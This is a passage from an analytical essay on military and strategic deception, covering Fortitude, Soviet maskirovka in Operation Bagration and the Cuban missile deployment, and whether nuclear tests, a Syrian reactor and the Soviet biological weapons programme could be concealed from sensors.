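The true figures differ slightly, probably because they are counts of different things, but the error is large in every row. Podliska and colleagues attribute the estimates of spring 1944 to rivalry between German offices as well as to the double agents, so the deception does not account for all of the error.

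The miscount made a second, larger invasion seem possible. By late July the Allies had the equivalent of 33 divisions in the field in Normandy. That left 14 of the 47 they had started with, too few for such an invasion, but an analyst who believed they had started with 89 would have thought 56 were still waiting.

Germany kept large forces at the Pas de Calais, though the counts differ. Tavares counts seven divisions fit for offensive use, while MI5 lists two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* gives 22. Most of the difference probably comes from whether the count includes the whole garrison or only the units that could have joined a counterattack.

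MI5 says that these forces stayed throughout July and August. *The Breakout and Pursuit to the Seine*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, says that the main forces stayed until nearly the end of July and that the first armoured division left for Normandy on 19 July. The official history's date is the better one to use, and it still means that Germany waited six weeks for an attack that the Allies were not planning.

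### How much did Fortitude change?

Many historians rate Fortitude very highly. The Liberation Trilogy's *A BODYGUARD OF LIES* quotes Michael Howard, a British historian of wartime deception, calling it perhaps the most complex and successful deception in the history of war. Mary Kathryn Barbier, a historian at Mississippi State University, dissents most strongly. According to the publisher's summary of her book *D-Day deception* (2009), other factors contributed at least as much to the victory, and the Allies could have won without the deception. In another edition's description, she criticises a "persistent tendency to exaggerate" the deception's effect on German operations.

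Maxmin sets out Barbier's reasons before arguing the opposite case. The Germans expected an attack at the Pas de Calais before Fortitude began. Their generals disagreed about where to put their reserves, which left Normandy badly prepared. Allied aircraft also prevented an effective counterattack. A sceptical HistoryNet column adds her point that bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever Hitler ordered.

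Her case looks strongest for Norway, where Hitler kept 13 army divisions in the spring of 1944. Bacon's figures show that 12 divisions were already there in 1943, and Jodl told interrogators after the war that Hitler had always feared an invasion of Scandinavia, so he might well have kept most of the garrison in place without Fortitude North, the northern deception. The Military History Quarterly article calls the garrison's presence in 1944 a spectacular payoff for Fortitude North. The deception may have helped to keep the divisions there, since in late May Hitler cancelled the transfer of five of them to France after new reports of a threat.

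Barbier is also right that the Germans already expected the invasion at Calais, and the deceivers chose their story because Germany was inclined to believe it. But that expectation does not easily explain why the belief survived the landings. By 23 July the Allies had put more than 1.3 million troops ashore in Normandy. To keep thinking this was a diversion, German commanders needed to believe in another army of comparable size, and the double agents had reported one. FAS's *Fortitude South*, a US Army bulletin, notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports when he met the head of the high command. MI5 records that Rundstedt overruled a proposal by Rommel to move divisions from Calais to Normandy.

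The argument about transport is harder to judge. Allied air attacks slowed German movement. The Canadian official history, reproduced by Project 44, quotes a German regiment's advice in July to allow at least three times as long as before for a march. If a division ordered to Normandy on 8 June would once have needed five days, then at three times as long it would have arrived on 23 June, nearly four weeks before the first armoured division left the Fifteenth Army. Some divisions would have taken longer, and some would have arrived short of fuel and tanks. But four armoured and motorised divisions did get through in the early weeks, so the journey was possible. Bombing also cannot explain why Hitler stopped a division that he had already ordered to move.

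There is therefore good evidence that Fortitude delayed German reinforcements, but weaker evidence that the delay decided the campaign. The Canadian official history says that the forces at Calais "could probably have turned the scale", but it also gives great weight to Allied numbers, ships and aircraft, and to Hitler's interference with his generals. Barbier may be right that the Allies would have won anyway, but without the deception they would have had to fight more German divisions in June, when their foothold was smallest.

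## What did Soviet maskirovka hide, and what gave it away?

Sixteen days after the Normandy landings, the Red Army attacked in Belorussia, now Belarus, with a much larger force than Germany had expected there. The operation, code-named Bagration, depended on hiding a real army, unlike Fortitude, which had shown Germany a fictitious one. Bagration's planners followed a doctrine called maskirovka, which Soviet officers used again in 1962 to hide the shipment of nuclear missiles to Cuba.

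### More than camouflage

English writers often translate "maskirovka" as "camouflage". Glantz (1989), in *Soviet Military Deception in the Second World War*, objects that this is too narrow because the Russian word covers everything from spreading false information by the high command to hiding one soldier's foxhole. The official Soviet definition includes misleading the enemy about how ready the troops are and what their commander plans. Maskirovka therefore includes both denial and deception.

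*A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016) lists four forms of maskirovka. Concealment hides men, equipment or intentions. Simulation creates false ones, such as a camp of dummy tanks with a few real vehicles driving about. Soviet researchers concluded that a false site became much more believable if a tenth of the men and equipment in it were real. A demonstration shows the enemy real troops in a misleading place, and the troops may not know that they are a diversion. Disinformation spreads lies and half-truths.

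Maskirovka was also the commander's responsibility, whereas any unit can camouflage itself without consulting anyone. According to Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, a Soviet commander decided on maskirovka together with the attack at the start of planning, and the staff wrote both into one plan. Soviet planners could also deceive their own soldiers and civilians if that helped the operation, while American doctrine, as Maier describes it, directs military deception only at enemy forces.

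Maier argues that the aim of maskirovka has changed since the Second World War. Soviet commanders then wanted the enemy to believe one false picture, but in Ukraine in 2014 Russia put more effort into leaving its opponents unsure of what was happening. Daniel and colleagues call the first kind misleading deception and the second ambiguity-increasing deception.

### Bagration: a hidden army in Belorussia

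In the spring of 1944 the German Army Group Centre held Belorussia with about 850,000 men. The Soviet forces opposite had about a million, too few to be sure of success. According to Curtis King's chapter in Christopher Rein's edited collection *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018), the Soviet high command brought in over 400,000 more men, 3,000 tanks and assault guns, and 10,000 guns, mortars and rocket launchers. The railways used more than 126,000 freight cars to carry the supplies.

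On 29 May the high command told the four attacking army groups how to hide all this. Troops could move only at night, except in small groups when the weather kept aircraft on the ground. Loaded trains went forward in the dark and came back by day, with covers to hide that they were empty. New units waited at least 50 kilometres behind the front until the last week, and took up their attack positions only one or two nights before the attack. Newly arrived artillery could not fire, while the guns already there kept firing at their usual rate. Commanders who went forward to study the ground could dress as privates. In the front line, soldiers went on digging defences and laying false minefields.

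A sudden radio silence can warn a listener that something is about to happen. King thinks this risk was small in 1944 because Soviet units used their radios as little as possible almost all the time along the whole front, so a quiet sector did not stand out.

The General Staff also ordered commanders far to the north and south to simulate troop concentrations. Near the Moldavian border, one army group had to simulate eight or nine extra divisions between 5 and 15 June. Pirnie reports that it had to defend its dummy tanks with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and photograph the dummies from the air to check how convincing they looked. When the Fifth Guards Tank Army left Ukraine for Belorussia, the troops who stayed behind made tread marks, broadcast engine noise and sent scripted imitations of its radio traffic, including some messages in deliberately weak code. These tricks only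 partly worked, apparently because German agents reported the mock-ups.

The location of the Soviet tank armies was a more persuasive sign, and it was genuine. These armies had been crucial to the Soviet victories of 1943, so German analysts expected the next main attack to come wherever they were. All except the Fifth Guards stayed in Ukraine, where the Germans could hear their normal radio traffic. King describes them as headquarters with few tanks, while Pirnie writes that three of them were gathering for a real attack towards Lvov, which was to follow Bagration. On either account, the Germans located these armies correctly but wrongly concluded that the main attack must come from the same place.

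Germany expected that attack to come in northern Ukraine, partly because its own generals would have chosen to attack there. Bacon recounts that Reinhard Gehlen, who ran German army intelligence on the eastern front, forecast a "calm summer" for Army Group Centre. Germany moved the LVI Panzer Corps, almost the only mobile reserve in Belorussia, south to Ukraine on 20 May according to Pirnie, or 30 May according to King. The dummy divisions cannot have caused this transfer, because the order for them set a start date of 5 June. The Germans' existing beliefs and the tank armies in Ukraine explain the transfer better.

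Despite the concealment, three German armies in Belorussia detected preparations in front of them, and they were right about most of the places and roughly right about the timing. But on 2 June Gehlen's office dismissed the activity as an apparent deception. Stalin had made a similar mistake in 1941, when he dismissed accurate reports of German preparations to invade as a Western trick to draw him into a war.

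The German high command did not grasp the scale of the attack. The Red Army had an advantage of at least ten to one where it meant to break through, and it staggered the opening attacks over three days, so that they looked like separate actions. The Germans did not recognise until 28 June that the Soviet columns were heading for Minsk, behind Army Group Centre, and by then it was almost too late to escape. Pirnie puts the German loss at about 25 divisions, or 350,000 men.

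Hitler contributed to the disaster by refusing the army group commander's request on 20 May to withdraw to a shorter line. He wanted the troops to hold fortified towns near the front even if the enemy surrounded them, and better intelligence might not have changed his mind. Moving at night to preserve secrecy slowed the Soviet railways, and Stalin agreed to postpone the attack from 14 to 23 June.

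Pirnie found no evidence that Soviet planners had anything like Ultra to show them what the Germans believed. They judged the results of their deception from their own reconnaissance and from questioning captured officers. Such poor feedback was probably enough because they were encouraging a belief the Germans already held.

### Anadyr: nuclear missiles for Cuba

Germany had known in 1944 that an attack was coming somewhere, but in 1962 Soviet planners had to get missiles to Cuba, 145 kilometres from the American coast, while the United States believed that none were on the way. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to counter the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and planned to reveal the deployment on a visit to Cuba in November. Absher, who worked on the CIA's Cuba estimates that year, writes in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that Khrushchev expected President Kennedy to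 accept missiles that were already in place.

*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), the source for much of what follows, relies heavily on the memoirs of Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the operation. Planning began with five officers and no typists, so a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal. Khrushchev approved a handwritten plan on 7 July. From May to October, officials carried every message about the deployment by hand because they did not trust even coded radio. American listeners therefore had no radio messages about it to intercept.

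The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, and told the troops they were going somewhere cold, so a soldier who talked carelessly would only have spread the cover story. They told missile engineers that the destination was Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. Many units packed skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. When a general in Cuba asked why, Gribkov told him to "think like an adult", because tropical clothing in the kits could have given the operation away.

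The first delegation to Cuba arrived in May among a group of agricultural experts, and the commander of the Soviet missile forces travelled with it under the name "Engineer Petrov". In July another 67 specialists flew in, posing as machine operators and irrigation experts. Most knew nothing about these jobs, and their superiors urged them to learn the basics from the few real experts travelling with them.

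Trains took the men and equipment by night to eight ports, four in the north and four on the Black Sea. Nobody there could write, telephone or leave the area while the ships were loading. Crews put tractors and harvesters on the top decks, boarded up military equipment so that it looked like part of the ship, and covered crated missiles with metal sheets to hide them from infrared photography. Each captain learned the destination by opening a sealed envelope at a set point in the Atlantic.

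Captains often declared Conakry, Guinea, as their destination and reported much less cargo than they carried. In the Turkish straits, where local pilots normally guided ships, crews lowered parcels of vodka and caviar to keep the pilots from coming aboard. The soldiers spent most of the voyage, usually 18 to 20 days, below covered hatches in temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. They came up for air in small groups at night.

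Some of these measures attracted attention. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes how the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, noticed blank cargo manifests and ships whose declared cargo was less than they could carry. A false declaration hides a cargo but creates a discrepancy that an observer can find. The Americans suspected the ships carried arms but couldn't tell whether these were defensive weapons, which Cuba had a right to receive, or something worse.

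At Mariel, one of three Cuban ports that received missiles and warheads, a wall hid the docks from anyone on land, and people living within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Crews unloaded anything that resembled farm machinery by day and weapons by night. The first missiles arrived on 8 September. Convoys took them inland at night, with Soviet escorts who wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders only in Spanish. People who saw the convoys pass were bound to talk, because the missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes, and crews sometimes had to move or demolish a peasant's shack to get round a corner.

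### Denials and true reports

Soviet officials denied the deployment. On 4 September the ambassador in Washington, Anatoli Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. A week later the official news agency, TASS, issued a public denial. On 17 October a Soviet intelligence officer brought Robert Kennedy a personal message from Khrushchev repeating the assurance. By then, American analysts had already identified the missiles in photographs.

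Soviet and Cuban planners dealt with the witnesses by adding to their reports. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer, whose account Hansen follows, they leaked accurate information about the deployment through Cuban exile groups and their newspapers, mainly in Miami, because they knew that the CIA did not trust these sources. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted about 17,000 letters that Cubans had written between June and September, telling friends and relatives in the United States about the troops and missiles. In late September it let them all through. The CIA ignored the letters, as the Cubans had expected.

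The leaks worked because the analysts had good reason for their distrust. Refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba before any arrived. They had also reported African troops with rings in their noses and Mongolians lurking in the countryside. Clark writes that American intelligence received about 3,500 human reports of missiles before the crisis, and that CIA director John McCone later estimated that only six were accurate.

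It is hard to judge how much the leaks added. Hansen cautions that the Cuban officer's account is the only one published by a former member of that service, and the analysts were already dismissing such reports before the letters arrived. Leaking the truth was also dangerous, since it would work only until the Americans checked one of the accurate reports.

Other measures kept the Americans from learning how many Soviet troops had arrived. The soldiers left the ships in civilian clothes and kept almost complete radio silence. By late October about 41,900 were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate. Reporters and diplomats had seen young Russians sightseeing in Havana in checked shirts and cheap trousers, but they could not work out the total from such sightings.

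### What the U-2 photographed

On 19 September American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Khrushchev would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Absher explains that the Soviet Union had never placed such missiles outside Warsaw Pact territory, and the analysts thought Khrushchev would not risk the American reaction. The agencies also lacked photographs that might have corrected them, because officials had held back flights over the interior of Cuba by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. The officials feared that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile would shoot one down just before the midterm elections.

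McCone pressed for the flights and Kennedy approved them. An American agent on the island had helped to identify the area of San Cristóbal in western Cuba, so at least one human report had got through the noise. On 14 October a U-2 flew over the area and took 928 photographs in six minutes.

The launch sites were much harder to hide than the troops. A launcher stood on a large concrete slab among buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable. Soviet doctrine preferred to put such sites in forests, but most of Cuba's woods were sparse. Sharaf Rashidov, the politician who led the first delegation, had claimed the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could believe this. Canvas could cover a trailer but not hide its size, and the whole site stood out from the air.

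The builders also kept to the standard Soviet layout, which helped the analysts recognise the missiles, although Soviet habits had earlier misled them about whether missiles would come to Cuba at all. Corona satellites had photographed such missiles inside the Soviet Union, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6, had photographed their operating manuals. Using both sources, the analysts could identify the missiles and calculate when each site would be ready to fire.

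Nobody tried to hide the missiles from the air until Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October. The crews then stretched nets over them and daubed the canvas with mud, which at best might obscure how many there were. Hansen blames optimistic early assessments that nobody challenged, and suggests that maskirovka specialists in every unit would have helped. Using nets from the start might have delayed the discovery, and Khrushchev needed secrecy only until November. But the sites would still have had slabs, buildings and cables, and Hansen doubts they could have stayed hidden for long.

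The Soviet Union kept the missiles secret for a little over a month after the first ones landed. About half of the 36 medium-range missiles were ready for fuelling by late October, but crews had not programmed any of them for flight. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove them. Clark counts the discovery as an intelligence success because it came before the missiles were ready. But in February 1963 the president's intelligence advisers called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise" in a ten-page report that never mentions denial or deception.

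### Spies, satellites and the argument of the 1980s

A spy had helped the United States interpret its reconnaissance photographs in 1962, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union used spies to learn about American satellites. The spies whose cases American analysts reviewed in 1982 and 1983 had together revealed major secrets about how the satellites took photographs and intercepted signals. Bruce names among them William Kampiles, who had worked for the CIA; Christopher Boyce, a contractor's employee who spied with Andrew Daulton Lee; and Geoffrey Prime, of the British interception agency GCHQ.

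Soviet planners knew how the satellites worked, but this does not prove that they were using that knowledge to deceive the West. In 1983 President Reagan signed a directive warning that the Soviet Union had a programme to counter Western satellites and interception, and might also be deceiving the West about its basic policies, such as those on arms control. His staff had noticed that Soviet propaganda for Western academics and journalists, which portrayed the country as unthreatening, resembled what the CIA's secret sources were reporting, and wondered whether Soviet intelligence was supplying both. The resemblance was weak evidence, because the two would also have agreed if Soviet officials were repeating the official line in private, or if some of it was true.

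In 1984 about 75 senior officials and experts met for two days to debate Soviet deception. They all accepted that the Soviet Union practised deception in military operations, but disagreed over whether it had ever practised strategic deception against the United States, or could. Few, if any, changed their minds. Bruce, who wrote the report on the meeting for CIA director William Casey, divided the participants into "believers", "non-believers" and "agnostics". The believers included Casey and several White House and Senate officials. Their opponents included the head of the National Security Agency and the CIA's chief of counterintelligence. Many CIA operations officers were wary because an earlier hunt for a Soviet master plot had damaged their own work.

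Those who believed that the Soviet Union was giving the United States a false picture of its policy as a whole could point to Cuba, where Soviet leaders had lied to an American president about nuclear weapons, and to underground bunkers that the Soviet Union had disguised as research sites. It was also hiding a large biological weapons programme at the time. These examples show that it could keep important military secrets, but not that it was carrying out the broader deception.

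In 1985 the intelligence agencies completed a two-volume estimate on Soviet strategic deception, their first on Soviet deception in nearly thirty years. Bruce calls it balanced and says readers found it informative, but it did not fully satisfy the critics on the Senate committee's staff. Searching the files further was unlikely to satisfy them, because the files would look the same whether the Soviets had deceived the agencies successfully or had not tried.

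## Which dangerous activities can be hidden from a known sensor?

The Soviet missile sites in Cuba stood out from the air, while India's engineers hid most signs of their test preparations from satellites. Skill explains part of the difference, but the activities themselves explain much of it. A hider's chances depend first on how large the signature is compared with the sensor's detection threshold, the smallest signal the sensor can reliably tell from its background. They also depend on whether the hider can remove the signature and still carry on the activity. A tank still works after a night under a tarpaulin, but a reactor can't run without giving off heat. Finally, they depend on how many innocent activities leave the same traces, since even a perfect recording is little help if many of them could have produced it.

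By these measures a nuclear explosion is very hard to hide, a reactor is easier, and a biological weapons programme is easier still.

### Nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already operates a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System. Its seismic stations record waves in the ground, and other stations detect sound in the oceans, detect very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. By early 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

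The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty specifies where its monitoring stations go, so anyone planning a test knows where the sensors are. This knowledge is much less useful for hiding than knowing a satellite's orbit. Seismic waves spread through the Earth in all directions, and the seismometers record continuously, so there is no gap in coverage like the one between satellite passes. The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared.

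A hider can still make the explosion smaller. The US National Research Council's report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives detection odds for explosions in hard rock in the parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa where seismic waves travel well. The network's main stations, as they stood in 2007, would detect a blast equal to 90 tonnes of TNT nine times in ten and a 35-tonne blast one time in ten. If an observer gives 90 tonnes as the threshold, a blast just below it would therefore still very probably be detected. A state that wants a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection has to cut the yield, the energy the explosion releases, to about 35 tonnes.

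The risk of detection also grows with every test. If each test independently has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, the chance that all of them go undetected is 73 per cent for three tests and 35 per cent for ten. Nuclear states have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon.

In February 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, publicly gave a higher figure for the network's capability, about 500 tonnes or more, which is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure covers the whole world, and he used it for identifying a possible nuclear test as well as detecting one, which probably explains why it is so far above 90 tonnes. On either figure, he overstated the network's capability in October 2025 when he said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2025).

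India's last two announced nuclear tests, on 13 May 1998, did not register on seismic systems outside the country, as Burr notes. Foreign seismologists could not tell from their instruments whether the explosions had been very small or had not happened at all. A state could therefore hide a small test, or claim one it had never carried out, and the foreign seismic record would look the same.

### Muffling a blast

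A state can also weaken the seismic signal without making the explosion smaller, by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The blast then shakes the surrounding rock much less than it would if the device were packed tightly against it. This is a form of denial that seismologists call decoupling.

In 1966, the United States tested whether an underground cavity could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion. Two years earlier, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion called Salmon had left a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. In an experiment called Sterling, scientists exploded a 0.38-kiloton (380-tonne) device inside it. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) reports that they wanted to compare the signals from the two blasts, and that they also set off about two tons of ordinary explosive in a nearby hole. The cavity weakened the signal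 by a factor of about 70, so the Sterling explosion looked like one of about 5 tonnes.

In the first analysis of Sterling, the frequencies in the signal did not match the simplest theory of decoupling. *Sterling revisited*, a later study of the original recordings, traced the mismatch to a failure to account properly for noise and found that the experiment had matched the theory almost perfectly. Decoupling therefore looks real and predictable, at least in salt.

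But Sterling was an unusually favourable case. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the Academies committee's estimate that a cavity in rock would weaken the signal by a factor of only 20 to 40. The committee also warned that the evidence comes from very few experiments, most of them with chemical explosives, and that nobody can predict the factor well for larger blasts or outside salt. A careful hider would therefore have to plan for the worst case. Sterling's scientists also used a cavity left by an earlier explosion fourteen times larger, which they did not need to hide. A state starting in secret would have to excavate one, and the committee recommended looking for signs of such preparations.

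Even if muffling hides a nuclear test from seismometers, it does not remove the radioactive gas. The National Research Council judged that at least half of tests of around a kiloton or more might release enough xenon for the network's air samplers to detect it beyond the test site, even when experienced testers carried them out.

Another possible trick is to hide a nuclear explosion among mining companies' large chemical blasts, which resemble it. The committee thought this less credible in 2012 than its predecessors had ten years earlier, because seismologists had become familiar with the mining regions and the usual timing of their blasts.

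The committee concluded that muffling and mine blasts could plausibly hide a nuclear test of up to a few kilotons in some parts of the world, but only up to a few hundred tonnes in well-monitored places. It considered Russia and China the most capable of hiding tests this way. It also judged that each would probably need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside its past experience, and that a completed monitoring network and American sensors would probably detect those tests even if they were muffled. Remote sensors would almost certainly miss a test of less than a tonne, but the committee found no significant advantage in testing at that level.

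Liang reports the committee's view that tests between those extremes, from 100 tonnes to a kiloton, could help a state improve its weapon designs. The network's public detection threshold falls in the middle of that range even for unmuffled tests.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In 2026 the United States accused China of using that gap. In his *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February, DiNanno (2026) said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its testing, and had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

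Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). China's ambassador in Vienna then cited Floyd's reply in rejecting the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But China was accused of muffling the test, and the network could easily miss a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes, so its failure to detect one was only weak evidence that there had been none.

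On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 450 miles away (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Floyd issued a second, more cautious statement that day, saying that the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from its data alone.

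The size of the signal is compatible with the American claim. The Academies report gives a formula for converting magnitude to yield in hard rock where waves travel well:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of 10 to the power of −1.7 kilotons, or about 0.02 kilotons (20 tonnes). In places where seismic waves travel poorly, the same magnitude gives about 50 tonnes. If a cavity in rock had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, a 20-tonne signal could have come from an explosion of 400 to 800 tonnes. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, gave Brumfiel similar estimates. A test of the alleged size could therefore have produced the signal, but the calculation assumes that there was an explosion and that it was muffled.

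The evidence for an explosion is NORSAR's finding that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces more shear waves because two sides of a fault slide past each other. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

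This judgement is much easier with a strong signal. In February 2022, stations as far away as Alaska recorded a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Lop Nur test site. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the event's waves were roughly a hundred times larger than the ones from 2020. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that they resembled waves from earlier earthquakes in the region more than those from past nuclear tests.

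Small innocent events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for faint signals that matched those of known events. The search covered an area a little larger than France and found 30 events, only one of which appeared in the network's final bulletin. Two thirds of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. A computer had detected the events, and analysts had not yet checked them.

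The region had a dozen such events on 22 June alone, so a small tremor there is no evidence of a test. The American case depends on the explosion-like waves and on the claim that they came from the test site. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese foreign policy institute, points out that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events lie more than 100 kilometres from the site. Such weak signals are hard to locate, so the distance doesn't settle whether they came from there. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez looked for supporting signs in satellite photographs, but the photographs were inconclusive.

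The United States may have other intelligence that it has not published, but Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether it does. Outside observers are uncertain based on the public evidence, and further study of the same recordings may not change that.

A prompt inspection might have settled the question. The National Research Council judged that inspectors would probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tonnes if they knew fairly precisely where to look and nobody obstructed them. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve its sensors. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that the country set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to learn how to detect muffled blasts better.

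### A reactor in the Syrian desert

Unlike an explosion, a reactor stays in one place for years, so satellites have many chances to photograph it. But its builder can also cover it. In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the east of the country. American officials later said that North Korea had helped and that the design resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

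The builders disguised the reactor hall with light outer walls and a false roof, so that from above it looked like a plain square building. American satellites photographed it clearly, and analysts found it odd, but the disguise kept them from identifying it at first. They saw none of the usual signs of a reactor, such as an obvious cooling system or heavy power lines.

Photographs taken inside the building exposed Syria's reactor. Israeli intelligence obtained them in 2007, reportedly by copying files from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was visiting Vienna. They showed parts of the reactor under construction, which analysts could compare with what they knew of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. The photographs also helped analysts interpret what satellite pictures showed, including the works that would carry cooling water from the river.

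Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up a new building in their place. It said the old one had been a military site with no nuclear purpose. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium in their samples. Syria blamed Israeli munitions for the particles, which the agency thought unlikely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

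The false roof hid the reactor's shape, but it might not have worked for much longer. The reactor had not yet started, so it gave off no heat or radioactive gas. Once running, it would have had to release its heat into the river, where an infrared camera might have detected it. Syria probably could not have hidden the reactor's operation for years from an observer who already found the building strange.

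### Biological weapons

A biological weapons programme may give off nothing that a distant sensor can detect. Its buildings, equipment and staff can closely resemble those of a vaccine factory, and some of the staff may also make vaccines. Satellite photographs of the site would not show what is growing inside.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The treaty came into force in 1975 and provided for no routine inspections. At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, did do civilian work, so its cover was partly true, but it also secretly ran a large part of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

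Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and satellites had photographed some of the sites. The agencies did not know how large the programme was or how it was organised until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts visit.

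The experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They came away convinced that the work had been military, although their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and denied everything. Even inside the laboratories, inspectors could find only equipment that had a possible innocent use. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had described. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme.

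Despite its size, the organisation kept its main secret for about fifteen years before a senior insider defected to the West. Nobody can count the programmes of this kind that no defector has exposed, so we cannot conclude that defectors eventually expose them all.

The Soviet programme had left one clear signature ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city with a military biological laboratory, and killed at least 66 people within weeks. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

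The false explanation was plausible because a natural outbreak could look similar. Anthrax infects livestock naturally, it had occurred in the region before, and people catch it from contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory, but they had no access to the patients or the bodies, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had removed hospital records.

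Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. In 1988 Soviet officials presented their account to scientists in the United States, and Meselson and some others found it plausible. They had heard detailed medical evidence from qualified people, but all of it had come through the Soviet government. These scientists were misled, in the sense used here. Others doubted the account but could not disprove it.

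Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. With an American colleague, they showed in 1993 that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, which bad meat could not explain. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in 1994, and they helped refute the bad-meat account that Meselson had once found believable.

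An outside observer could have worked out the wind from weather data in 1979, but only people inside the Soviet Union could collect the locations of the victims.

| Activity | Signature | What a known sensor sees | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear test | Strong seismic waves, often radioactive gas | A clear signal at many stations | The sensors themselves |
| Small muffled test (alleged, China, 2020) | Weak seismic waves | A tremor that could be natural or industrial | Nothing conclusive in public |
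| Reactor at Al Kibar | Shape and cooling system; heat once running | An unexplained building | Photographs from inside, then uranium particles |
| Biopreparat | Laboratories and production equipment | Apparent medicine and vaccine plants | A defector in 1989 |
| Anthrax release at Sverdlovsk | A cluster of deaths | An outbreak that bad meat might explain | Preserved tissue and a map of the victims |

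## Would a perfectly rational observer still be deceived?

An observer that cannot see through a disguise can still allow for the chance that one is present. How much this protects it depends on what it knows about its adversary. In the models of persuasion that Little (2023) reviews, a fully rational listener understands the speaker's strategy and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Such an observer knows how often its adversary hides or lies, but not whether it is doing so in a particular case.

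### What an empty picture is worth

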